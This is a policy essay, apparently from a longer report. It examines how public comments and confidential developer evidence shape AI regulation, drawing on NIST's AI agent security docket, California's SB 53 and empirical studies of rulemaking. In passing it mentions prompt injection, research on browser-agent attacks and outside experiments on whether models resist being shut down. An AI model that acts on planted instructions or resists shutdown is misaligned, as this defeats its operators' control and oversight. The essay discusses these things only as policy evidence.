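In Tran and colleagues' data, universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures don't support the claim in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses stand out only for citing their own preprints, which made up 64.1% of their self-citations, against 38.5% for universities, and the business figure is based on 117 citations.

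A laboratory that ran the relevant experiment ought to cite it, but self-citation is a problem when nobody else has been able to check the work. This is more likely with an unreviewed paper about a private system.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who distinguished several roles for experts in policy. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the options to a preferred one. An honest broker explains what the evidence implies for each of a range of options. A science arbiter answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others. In a dispute over a compute threshold, an issue advocate would argue for 10²⁷ operations, an honest broker would show which dangerous models each of several thresholds would miss, and a science arbiter would report how closely compute correlates with results on a particular test.

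Tran and colleagues regard civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite every kind of source at two to three times the rate of businesses. They consider universities and government bodies closer to science arbiters, and they call businesses issue advocates because businesses cite less and rely more on their own standing.

I don't think the citation counts can support these labels. A campaign group that cites 40 papers of four kinds, all favouring the same policy, is still advocating. A company can cite nothing and still explain fairly what three different rules would cost. Pielke's distinction depends on which options a comment presents. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record this or examine how commenters used each citation. They also suggest that the roles may belong to particular organisations rather than whole sectors, which fits their self-citation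 results better.

The study's more cautious conclusion is sounder: it found little sign that businesses overwhelm AI dockets with technical citations, which is one way information capture could occur. The study did not cover companies' other routes to officials, including lobbying and private meetings.

### What a citation count misses

A citation count can reveal little about a filing's quality. The comments on AI agents that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, collected in early 2026 show this. AI agents are systems that take actions, such as sending email or running code, rather than only producing text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gave the public 60 days, until March 9, to describe the threats to such systems and the defences that work. *Securing AI Agent Systems*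 (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies.

Anthropic (2026) supplied evidence that few others could have. On the most complex tasks, its model Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks. Experienced users let Claude act without approving each step about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more. The finding about experienced users would be useful to an official considering whether to require human approval of every action, because it suggests that people stop reading the approval prompts and supervise in another way.

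Of the filing's 25 footnotes, 15 cite Anthropic's own work and the other ten cite government documents. These citations make the filing seem insular, even though its usage figures are more informative than many references to published papers would be. But Anthropic chose which figures to report, and they support its argument against relying on ever more detailed permission prompts. Outsiders cannot check them without the usage logs. Anthropic itself wrote that no single company's users are representative and asked other companies to publish similar data.

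Other filings drew on different kinds of evidence:

- Perplexity, an AI search company, cited published research, public records of software vulnerabilities and its own study of attacks on browser agents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, then posted a lightly adapted version of the comment as a preprint. A later commenter could cite it as research, although it began as a company's submission to a regulator.
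- The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, linked to preprints and to outside experiments on whether models resist being shut down.
- The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, relied partly on the trade press. FDD's *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a magazine article about a British government warning on prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The article counts as one citation, just as a controlled experiment would, but an official would learn more from the original warning.

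The self-citation rate that Tran and colleagues report for trade groups, 1.6% of the research cited, probably understates how much these groups rely on evidence from the companies they represent. The study counted a self-citation only when the source came from the commenter's own organisation, so it excluded trade groups' citations of their members. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, cites its members repeatedly in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), which links to pages by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

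The study's filters also remove some valuable evidence. NIST told commenters to enclose copies of any research or data that was not widely published, but Tran and colleagues kept only the first attachment to each submission, reasonably, since most of the extra files were duplicates or supplementary documents. They would therefore miss an unpublished test sent as an extra file but count a link to a news story. They also did not count standards or laws that a commenter named without a link or footnote.

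Dropping short comments mainly affects individuals, who wrote at least 8,327 of the 10,452. Most of them probably offered opinions rather than data. But an engineer's three-paragraph account of a serious failure would also be dropped, so the estimate for individuals covers only the minority who wrote at length.

There are smaller doubts about who is in each group. An automated tool sorted organisations by industry and was right for 84% of a test sample, though the researchers then kept only its more confident answers and sorted some organisations by hand. "Business" also includes many firms that have never trained a frontier model. The regression on types of evidence covers 26 dockets, not 40. These limits give little reason to doubt that businesses cite less, but they do mean the study can't establish whether businesses inform officials less.

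In May, NIST staff summarised the docket in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They reported wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some commenters sell the remedies. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that many filers want each agent to have a verifiable digital identity, and that several are promoting their own designs as the foundation.

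Evidence can also be missing because hardly any filers have a reason to supply it. Security standards might favour large companies that can afford to comply, but according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, only one filer, an association of app developers, raised this directly.

### What developers keep to themselves

The most useful evidence for a frontier AI rule is often in a developer's files. It includes exact training totals, unpublished tests, records of attempted misuse, and results from versions of a model without safeguards. A developer may withhold some of this because it would help competitors. It may withhold other parts, such as the wording that got a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because they would help criminals. It may also withhold evidence to avoid embarrassment, and an outsider usually can't tell which reason applies.

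This uncertainty weakens an otherwise strong argument for trusting voluntary disclosure. Suppose developers' failure rates on a safety test are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and officials know that every developer has run the test. If only those below 10% publish, officials will assume a silent developer fails about 15% of the time. A developer with a rate of 12% then does better by publishing. As more publish, officials' estimate for the rest rises, so others have reason to publish too, until nearly all have. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of this argument in 1981. It fails if developers can have a legitimate reason not to publish. A developer with a rate of 18% can say its results are confidential for security reasons, and officials can't assume the worst without also penalising companies for which that is true.

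NIST's procedure excluded such evidence by design. It promised to post comments "without change or redaction" and warned people not to include confidential business information. NIST also asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities and how to keep them secure, but anyone who answered with a specific, unfixed weakness would have made it public. Wallsten and Oh Lam's index of the filings does not list OpenAI or Anthropic as answering that question, though NIST had not marked it as a priority, so caution may not be the reason.

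Some of the missing evidence reaches the government privately. Anthropic wrote in its filing that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had, under a voluntary agreement, tested several Claude models before release and attacked their safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic said this work had materially improved its products, but the filing did not include the results.

### California's two channels

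In California, public and confidential evidence about frontier models goes to different offices. The California Department of Technology accepts only non-confidential material for its yearly review of definitions, while the state's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of safety incidents and of risks from their internal use of models.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, exempts three kinds of report from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from employees who use the law's whistleblower protections. The exemption covers entire reports, not just their dangerous passages. The legislature justified it by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

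The internal-use summaries are the hardest to access. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see them. State officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, but the clause allowing this does not list internal-use summaries. The anonymised annual reports that the law requires from 2027 cover incidents and whistleblowing, not these summaries. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that the bill originally required developers to publicly disclose these risk assessments, and that lawmakers removed the requirement.

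The department that reviews the definition each year and recommends changes has no clear right to see the summaries. Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so the summaries could contain some of the earliest signs that a definition based on 10²⁶ operations had become outdated. Unless another office passes on what it has learned, the department will have to rely on public contributions and published research.

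SB 53 requires developers to publish certain documents but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which an ordinary comment does not reveal.

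### The conflict with open rulemaking

A federal agency generally has to disclose the studies behind a binding rule. It can withhold trade secrets and national security information, but that doesn't make a rule based on secret evidence easy to defend. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit faulted the Federal Communications Commission for relying on staff studies of radio interference while redacting parts of them. The redacted passages were not trade secrets, so an AI regulator could have a stronger justification for withholding data, but its critics would still be unable to show that the hidden data were wrong.

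The law might not allow the agency to publish the data. Federal officials can face criminal penalties for releasing trade secrets without legal authority. Freedom-of-information law also exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A company need not prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

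Suppose an agency proposes a benchmark because a developer's confidential tests show that the benchmark identifies dangerous models. University researchers suspect that the developer tested only models that made the benchmark look good. If the agency publishes the results, it may break its promise to the developer. If it withholds them, the researchers cannot write a comment significant enough that the agency must answer it. If it ignores the results and uses weaker public data, it may choose a worse benchmark. Officials can reduce these problems, but no option avoids all three.

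### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is two-version filing, in which the developer gives officials a complete comment and puts a redacted copy in the docket with a summary of what it removed. Several federal agencies already accept comments this way. But the company with the most at stake writes the summary. Officials could reduce this problem by writing it themselves and publishing the number of tests, the number of failures and the scoring method. A court can examine the full version under seal, but judges are poorly equipped to find scientific errors in evidence that no opposing expert has seen.

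Controlled access would bring in those experts. In trade disputes, the US International Trade Commission lets lawyers for opposing companies read confidential business information if they agree to a protective order. An AI regulator could offer similar access to independent scientists, who would file confidential criticisms and short public conclusions. However, many qualified people work for competitors or hope to, and those who sign could not fully explain their objections to colleagues. The most hazardous material, such as instructions for a weapon, would need a much smaller group of readers, because a leak would be irreversible and could kill people, not just cost a company money as a leaked trade secret does.

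Government testing would reduce the need to trust developers' own results. Officials could run a test, publish the method and scores, and withhold the prompts. But developers currently cooperate voluntarily and could stop. Officials would also be defending a rule partly with their own undisclosed data, which the disclosure duty exists to prevent. An outside laboratory could check the statistics but not whether the withheld prompts measured danger.

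Congress or a state could instead require every developer to submit the same facts. This would stop companies from filing only favourable results and would give officials a complete set of training totals. But there are so few frontier developers that publishing averages may not hide individual totals. If an agency published the average for three companies, any two of them could combine their figures and calculate the third. It could publish ranges instead, stating only whether each model used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, or more. Ranges would be enough to compare thresholds at those points, but not to choose between thresholds of 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶.

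Anthropic and other commenters prefer a voluntary version, in which NIST would help companies share data about incidents and which defences work. Companies would probably be more willing to join if participation did not expose them to penalties. But they would still choose what to share, so the data might cover more solved problems than unsolved ones.

Delayed publication suits some security evidence. A developer could report a weakness privately, fix it and release the details later, as software companies commonly do. The details might come out after the comment period had closed, and the agency would need to reopen the question if they undermined its rule. Some information never becomes safe to publish. For example, a method for making a pathogen more dangerous remains dangerous after the developer withdraws the model that described it.

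Whistleblowers inside a company can correct a misleading record. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. It also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That prohibition seems broad enough to cover a comment to an agency. But an employee who only thinks the company has interpreted a benchmark too generously may have no danger or violation to report. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which may leave out some of the outside specialists who test models.

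Officials could combine these remedies according to the evidence they need. For a compute threshold, compulsory reporting with published ranges would reveal little confidential information and answer most of the question. For a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, I would favour government testing and a small group of cleared scientists from outside both the agency and the developer, authorised to publish their disagreement even if they had to omit the details. A university laboratory reading the docket still could not repeat the test, but it would know that qualified people had looked for flaws in it and whether they had found any.

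## Do comments change rules?

Final rules usually differ from their proposals, and some of the differences match what commenters requested. Published success rates for comments range from about one in ten to more than four in ten, largely because researchers count different things. None of the large studies establishes how often comments caused the changes.

### Why a changed rule is weak evidence

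Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report safety incidents within 24 hours, a trade association asks for 72, and the final rule allows 72. The association may have persuaded the agency. But White House reviewers may have demanded the same change, or the agency's own engineers may have reconsidered. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, list the last two possibilities, along with statutory deadlines and the threat of lawsuits, as forces that could drive most revisions. The agency may even have wanted 72 hours from the start. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, suggests that agencies sometimes "over-propose", asking for more than they want so they can appear responsive when they retreat.

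Influence can also leave no trace in the text. A company that persuades officials before they publish a proposal has nothing left to request, and supporters of a proposal succeed when it stays the same. Kinnard (2026) gives an example in *Why Comment?* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In 2021 the SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose why they buy back their own shares. Two senators and a consumer group supported the idea, while business groups asked for weaker requirements. In 2023 the SEC kept the requirements largely as proposed.

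Researchers usually measure responsiveness, or how much a final rule differs from the proposal in ways that commenters requested. By that measure the SEC was barely responsive, although one side got nearly everything it wanted. Business comments about how to estimate the rule's economic effects hardly changed its text, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in December 2023, partly because the SEC had not properly answered them.

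Researchers can't isolate the effect of comments by having officials read a random half of them and ignore the rest, because the law requires agencies to consider every significant comment. They instead study ordinary dockets and look for signs that a particular comment mattered.

### From whole rules to single provisions

Early researchers read the dockets by hand. In *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), Marissa Martino Golden compared the comments on eleven rules from three agencies with the final texts. Businesses dominated the comments at two of the agencies, but Golden found no undue business influence on the final rules. By contrast, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that rules shifted towards the preferences of business commenters but not those of other commenters.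 They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and then checked which way each rule had moved.

A scale from less regulation to more is crude because it doesn't distinguish a concession on an exposure limit from one on paperwork. Shapiro instead looked at individual issues. He found 708 in the comments on 12 rules from seven agencies, each rule with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies made a change on 42% of the issues. The rate was 54% for requests to clarify the wording and 38% for requests for a substantive change.

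Researchers can now use language models to compare individual requirements across thousands of rules. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection so far, with 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used models to split each rule into provisions (single requirements, permissions, prohibitions, conditions or exceptions) and each comment into separate claims. They then used other models to link the claims to provisions in the proposed and final rules.

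To see whether comments had affected the wording, they drew a sample of 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a provision that the agency had modified or added after the proposal. A model sorted the pairs by comparing the comment with both versions of the rule:

| What the final rule did | Modified provisions (800 pairs) | Added provisions (200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted wording from the comment | 10.8% | 26.0% |
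| Addressed the concern in the agency's own words | 11.8% | 32.0% |
| Rejected the suggestion, or showed no sign of influence | 77.4% | 42.0% |

The higher rates for added provisions may partly reflect how agencies write. An amendment usually keeps most of the agency's original sentence, while a new provision often fills a gap that someone pointed out.

Some of the matches are convincing. The Department of Transportation proposed requiring airlines to notify passengers when staff had loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. A commenter replied that airlines should also have to tell passengers when a wheelchair was not on the aircraft. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether the wheelchair is on board and whether it was too big to fit. The new duty is so close to the request that coincidence seems unlikely, though another commenter or an official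 could have had the same idea.

Shared wording can also be misleading evidence that a comment changed a rule. When the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted flight area, a commenter argued that a temporary flight restriction would suit pilots better because the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule limited activation to 36 days a year. Spangher and colleagues list this among their strongest examples of adopted wording, but the agency kept the restricted area that the commenter wanted to replace. The 36-day figure may well have come from the government's own plans.

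In a blind check of 70 pairs, a human reviewer confirmed 80% of those the model had labelled as adopted wording. The reviewer also found borrowed language in most of the pairs the model had labelled otherwise, so the true adoption rates may be higher.

A more serious problem is that people may mistake 10.8% for a commenter's chance of success. The sample contains only provisions that had already changed. In the dockets where Spangher and colleagues could compare a proposal with its final rule, agencies kept 80,246 provisions as they were, dropped 70,279 and modified only 12,466. The table is also based on far fewer comments than the headline total of 42.3 million. About 30.6 million of those went to the Federal Communications Commission, and the researchers had not yet run them through the matching process, except in a test on one proceeding.

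### How much of a proposal survives?

Researchers who compare provisions also report how many of them reach the final rule. Their estimates differ so much that they seem to describe different systems:

| Study | How the researchers matched old and new text | Sample | Share of proposed provisions that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* | Similar wording and grammatical structure | 954 pairs of rules | 32% |
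| Spangher and colleagues | Similar meaning, with a language model deciding uncertain cases | 6,954 dockets | 57% |
| Fan and Yao | A numerical similarity score with a low pass mark | 29 EPA rulemakings | 98% |

Most of the gap probably comes from how each study treats rewriting. Leahey, a law professor, breaks each obligation into an actor, a verb such as "must" or "may", an action and an object, and then looks for a sentence with a similar structure in the final rule. Suppose a proposal reads "A developer must report a safety incident within 15 days" and the final rule reads "Within 15 days of discovering a safety incident, the developer shall notify the Office". Leahey's method could easily count that as one obligation removed and another added. DOCKET's method would probably count it as the same provision, because the meaning hardly changed. Fan and Yao set such a low threshold for a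 match that they classed only 210 of 12,243 proposed obligations as dropped.

The samples also differ, and results vary widely by agency. Leahey found that 57% of proposed obligations survived at the Treasury Department but only 19% at the Department of the Interior. A single choice about how to match obligations can change the results about as much as the choice of agency. When Fan and Yao required a surviving obligation to stay in the same numbered section, the share of obligations they classed as substantially modified rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, largely because the EPA often renumbers sections between drafts.

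Leahey concludes that rulemaking works more like a filter than line-by-line editing, since agencies removed about 13,700 obligations and modified only about 2,050. In DOCKET, agencies similarly dropped more than five provisions for each one they modified. This gives Leahey's view some support, but the count of modified provisions is unreliable. When Spangher and colleagues examined those provisions more closely, they found that 39% had only cosmetic changes or clearer definitions, and another 24% were mismatched pairs about different topics.

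A low survival rate does not show that comments are powerful. Agencies can also drop a provision because a new administration dislikes it, a court has ruled against a similar rule, or another provision makes it redundant. Leahey found many final provisions with no counterpart in the proposal, as did Spangher and colleagues. Commenters had no chance to criticise the exact text of those provisions, even if courts would accept them as a logical outgrowth of the proposal.

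### Do heavily discussed requirements change more?

If comments change rules, agencies should revise requirements that attract many comments more often than those that attract few. Fan and Yao tested this on 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, using 70,075 comments. They were able to extract and verify 12,243 requirements from 29 of the rulemakings. The EPA revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest.

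That gap of 17.5 percentage points could arise even if comments had no effect. Consider two invented rules, one contentious and one routine:

| | Heavily addressed requirements | Of these, revised | Other requirements | Of these, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentious rule | 100 | 80 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Routine rule | 20 | 8 (40%) | 480 | 192 (40%) |
| Both together | 120 | 88 (73%) | 880 | 512 (58%) |

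Within each rule, comments make no difference to the chance of revision. Combining the rules produces a 15-point gap because the contentious rule attracted more comments and also changed more, perhaps after pressure from Congress or the White House.

Fan and Yao therefore compared requirements within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were still 1.54 times as high for requirements that many commenters addressed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which is consistent with a small negative effect, no effect or a fairly large positive effect. Only 168 requirements had attracted five or more commenters, too few to settle the question.

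Whether comments opposed or supported a requirement also made little visible difference to whether the EPA revised it. The agency revised 62.3% of requirements with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could be due to chance. If it simply followed the balance of opinion, it should have revised opposed requirements more often than supported ones. The comparison is rough because some requirements had both.

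The EPA revised about 6,300 of the 12,243 requirements, but commenters addressed only 684. Even if the EPA revised all 684, nearly nine in ten revisions were to requirements that nobody in the sample had discussed. This is good evidence that comments don't drive most changes in wording, but the count probably understates their reach. More than half of the EPA comments in the wider collection consisted only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments. Companies and associations often file their long technical comments that way, so some requirements that seemed to draw no comment may have received a detailed critique in a PDF.

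### Acknowledgement without change

Agencies mention far more comments than they act on. In *Hearing, not heeding* (2026), Alexander Love tracked the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Fan and Yao, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change to the text. Tran and colleagues report that Love explains this by arguing that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while staying free to decide policy.

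DOCKET finds a similar pattern in the agencies' own replies. When agencies responded to a comment, they agreed fully 25% of the time, agreed partly 11% of the time, and disagreed 35% of the time. Most of the remaining replies took no clear position. Agencies took up the wording of 74% of the comments they agreed with, compared with 2.6% of those they disagreed with. This is some of the better evidence that comments cause changes, because the agency itself connects the two. But officials who had already decided on a change have an obvious reason to credit the public for it.

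Shapiro's results for legal objections fit Love's explanation well. Comments on the legal basis of a rule received the longest replies, yet agencies agreed with only 14% of them, the lowest rate for any type, compared with 29% of economic comments. An agency can't easily concede that it lacks legal authority without abandoning the rule, but it knows a judge may read its answer. Issues raised by several commenters also got longer replies than issues raised by one, but were no more likely to succeed.

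Love's two-thirds is not the share of comments that failed, because an agency may cite a comment that supports the proposal, as the SEC did with the senators' letter on share buybacks. An agency may also use the preamble to clear up a misunderstanding without changing the binding text, which gives a useful answer to a commenter who asked what a term meant.

### Do businesses get more of what they want?

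Most research since 2006 supports the view that well-funded organisations do better than individuals and small groups. Kinnard's review cites studies in which wealthy organisations were more successful at getting agencies to cite their comments and at shaping the final rules, though it notes an exception. For *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord hand-coded a random sample of 182 rulemakings and found that tribal governments and local groups from communities exposed to pollution were among the organisations least likely to get the substantive changes they requested.

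This is partly because these organisations supply information officials can use. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) coded 300 comments on 30 rules from six agencies that regulate finance. Most simply provided information, and few threatened to involve Congress or the courts, even though banks can afford to sue. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, place more weight on litigation. They work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger public participation. Their earlier study of five energy and environmental proposals found that organised interests often filed enormous comments, which they think were meant for "packing the record" for later lawsuits. A detailed technical objection can both inform the agency and prepare a legal challenge, even if it doesn't mention one.

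Information seems to count for more than political power at the SEC. Kinnard examined comments from members of Congress on SEC rules between 2010 and 2022. Committee chairs and members of the majority party, who can do most to punish the agency, did not get more citations in the final rules than other members, but longer comments got more citations than shorter ones. Kinnard takes length as a sign of quality, but a simpler explanation for at least some of the effect is that longer letters make more points for the SEC to cite. A citation also shows only that officials noticed a comment, and Love's results suggest that many cited comments change nothing.

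There is much less evidence that officials favour a business over somebody else who makes the same argument. In the 12 rules Shapiro studied, agencies rejected 59% of requests for less stringent regulation, which businesses often want, and 65% of requests for more stringent regulation. Shapiro did not treat the difference as meaningful. Fan and Yao found that requirements discussed mostly by organisations tended to receive editorial changes, while those discussed mostly by individuals more often changed in substance. This apparent evidence against business influence is fragile. The EPA data do not show the names of organisations, so Fan and Yao used the titles of comments to guess which commenters were organisations, and they treated the phrase "on behalf of" as a sign of an individual. With a stricter method, organisations formed a majority on only 4 of 111 heavily addressed requirements,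 too few to compare. A comparison within the same rulemaking was also inconclusive.

Fan and Yao draw a more persuasive conclusion about an earlier stage. An affected person has to learn that a proposal exists, find the relevant requirement in a document that may run to 200 pages, and write an objection before the deadline. Companies pay people to do this, and they also meet officials privately. One study in Kinnard's review found that firms that commented and met with the Federal Reserve before it released rules had unusually large share-price gains, mostly associated with the meetings. Research on comments alone may therefore miss much of businesses' advantage.

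Fewer studies cover the European Commission, which consults before it proposes legislation to the European Parliament and the member states. The most comparable large study is Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), which covers 56 policy proposals and 2,696 interest groups. Klüver used software to estimate the groups' positions from their consultation submissions and compared those positions with the Commission's policy. Groups did better when their coalition as a whole supplied more information and had more citizen support and economic power. This resembles the American finding about information, but it suggests that counting individual winners can mislead, since a small group may succeed because powerful allies want the same thing. Klüver could not match comments to single provisions as the recent American studies do, and software that estimates a group's overall position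 may miss a small technical request that succeeded.

### Do comments change the science an agency cites?

A commenter may care more about the evidence behind a rule than about its wording. If an agency accepts a new study of how models behave in tests, for example, the study could affect several later rules. Desmarais, Hird and Costa (2019), in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, examined whether comments can change the evidence an agency uses. They chose a major EPA rule on hazardous air pollutants and compared the research cited before and after the comment period in its regulatory impact analysis, the document in which an agency estimates a rule's costs and benefits.

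They then used software to measure how closely each comment's text resembled the cited research. If a group's comments resembled studies that the EPA added, for instance, the group might have drawn the agency's attention to them. The EPA did change which research it cited, and the changes were most strongly associated with comments from members of Congress and industry groups. Desmarais and colleagues interpret this as support for the old political science theory that agencies, legislators and regulated industries exchange information mainly with one another.

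This is one of the few statistical tests of whether comments change an agency's evidence, but it covers only one rule. Similar text is also indirect evidence of influence. An industry comment about mercury from power plants will resemble a paper on the same subject even if nobody at the EPA found the paper through the comment. Members of Congress may have been repeating arguments that industry had given them, which would make the two groups' effects hard to separate. The result for Congress is also in some tension with Kinnard's finding that the SEC did not favour its most powerful overseers, although Kinnard compared members of Congress with one another, not with other commenters.

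An agency can also add citations without changing its mind. An earlier paper, *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015), found that agencies cited more research when a rule attracted more attention from the public, the press and political elites. Officials who expect opposition have good reason to gather more support for a decision they have already made. To show that comments improved the science, a researcher would have to check whether the agency corrected an error, changed an estimate or gave a weak study less weight. Desmarais and colleagues did not test for that, and counting citations would not reveal it.

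Spangher and colleagues deliberately left agencies' reasoning out of their matching. For disputed science, this gap matters more than uncertainty about the wording of rules. If a commenter proved that an agency had misread an experiment, and the agency corrected its explanation but kept the requirement, their measure would record no effect. Yet the correction could matter a great deal when the agency reviewed the rule or another agency relied on the same experiment.

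### Can these averages predict a frontier AI rule?

Most federal rules have little in common with a frontier AI rule. In a 2019 interview in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Rachel Potter gave the example of a rule that raised the government's allowance for employees' uniforms from $400 to $800. The EPA and the Federal Aviation Administration issued more than half of the final rules in DOCKET, and many of the aviation rules require airlines to inspect or repair a particular aircraft part. DOCKET contains only 11 final rules from NIST and none from the office that the FRONTIER Act would create.

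Shapiro's 12 rules are a better comparison because they were expensive, prominent and closely watched. As a loose guess based on those rules, officials writing the FRONTIER Act's regulations might make some change in response to roughly a third of the substantive issues that commenters raise and about half of the requests for clarification. The Act's 180-day deadline should lower the rate by leaving officials little time to revise their proposals, but a new office drafting in a hurry would probably make more mistakes for commenters to correct.

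The studies are more useful for predicting which requests will succeed. A developer that asks whether a later fine-tuning run counts towards the compute threshold, and suggests a sentence to settle it, has a good chance. So does a laboratory that points out a missing duty, such as reporting how often testers repeated an experiment, because agencies seem to borrow wording most often when they add something new. An objection that the whole rule exceeds the agency's authority will probably get a long reply and no change. It may still be worth filing, as the SEC case shows, because a court could later find the reply inadequate.

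Averages can't predict what will happen to the 10²⁶ threshold. In these data, changing that number would count as one modified provision, the same as changing the address where developers send their reports. An agency could accept hundreds of small suggestions and reject every comment on the threshold, and researchers would still record a high rate of responsiveness. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also rules out lowering the threshold, so a request for 10²⁵ would have no chance, however successful earlier commenters had been on other rules.

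The averages also come mainly from rules that agencies proposed before finalising, and interim final rules seem to change less. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *President Trump Is Shutting Out the US Public from Government Decisions* reports that six agencies had mostly not changed or withdrawn such rules in response to comments, though some were still under review. If officials used an interim final rule to meet the FRONTIER Act's deadline, Shapiro's rates would probably be too high.

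None of these researchers measured whether the changes made the rules better. If an agency raised a compute threshold because a developer had submitted a badly designed test, the developer's comment would count as a success under every method described here.

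## What do mass campaigns and AI-written comments do to the record?

Mass comment campaigns add thousands of submissions to a docket but usually few arguments. An agency can group the copies and answer each argument once, because the law requires it to address significant points, however many people make them. Language models can make the copies harder to group, because a campaign can use them to reword one letter thousands of times. An agency that uses language models to sort a docket may also overlook a technical point that only one laboratory raised.

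### How agencies group duplicates

An organisation that wants to influence a rule writes a short letter and asks its supporters to send it, usually through a web page that adds their names and submits the text. Its lawyers often file a much longer comment on the same rule. Judge-Lord argues in *Policy Influence* that researchers should treat the letters and the longer comment as parts of one lobbying effort.

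Very large dockets have become more common. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the published comments on rules on Regulations.gov, the website that many federal agencies use for comments. The number rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, although the early figures are less reliable because agencies joined the site gradually. Agencies did not open more dockets to match the increase, and a small number of dockets attracted most of the extra comments.

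Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments with MinHash, a method that quickly estimates how much wording two texts share. It approximates this ratio:

similarity = word sequences found in both texts ÷ word sequences found in either text

A form letter of 223 words contains 221 sequences of three consecutive words if none repeats. If a supporter adds a 20-word sentence at the end, the new letter has 241 sequences, so the similarity is 221 ÷ 241, or about 92%. Software that groups letters above 90% would treat the two as copies. If the added sentence describes a failed safety test and officials read only one representative letter, they will miss it. They could avoid this by having the software show every passage that differs from the form letter.

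Grouping also makes totals hard to interpret. The EPA often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. Its 2026 proposal on which waters federal law protects shows 121,798 comments received but only 2,095 posted. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) attributes this gap largely to 47 letter campaigns. Marcum and Haddad also found that anyone could inflate the number received. Until September 4, 2026, a commenter who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. In their test, one docket's count jumped from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited about 500,000 comments on a proposed rule for federal grants when the site had posted 164,654.

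### Who runs campaigns, and do they work?

Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,244 campaigns aimed at EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. Most were modest. The average campaign produced 10,487 submissions, but the median was only 408. According to a summary by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a research group at George Washington University, environmental groups sponsored 411 of the 691 campaigns listed by type of sponsor, and industry sponsored 198. For 720 campaigns, the researchers compared the EPA's responses with its responses to 417 comments that companies and other organisations had written themselves:

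| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references in the EPA's replies | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA clearly noticed the campaigns. As with letters to the SEC, length probably explains some of the gap in references, since the average campaign letter had 223 words. The gap in results is also weak evidence about persuasion, because campaigns mostly asked for stricter rules while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines.

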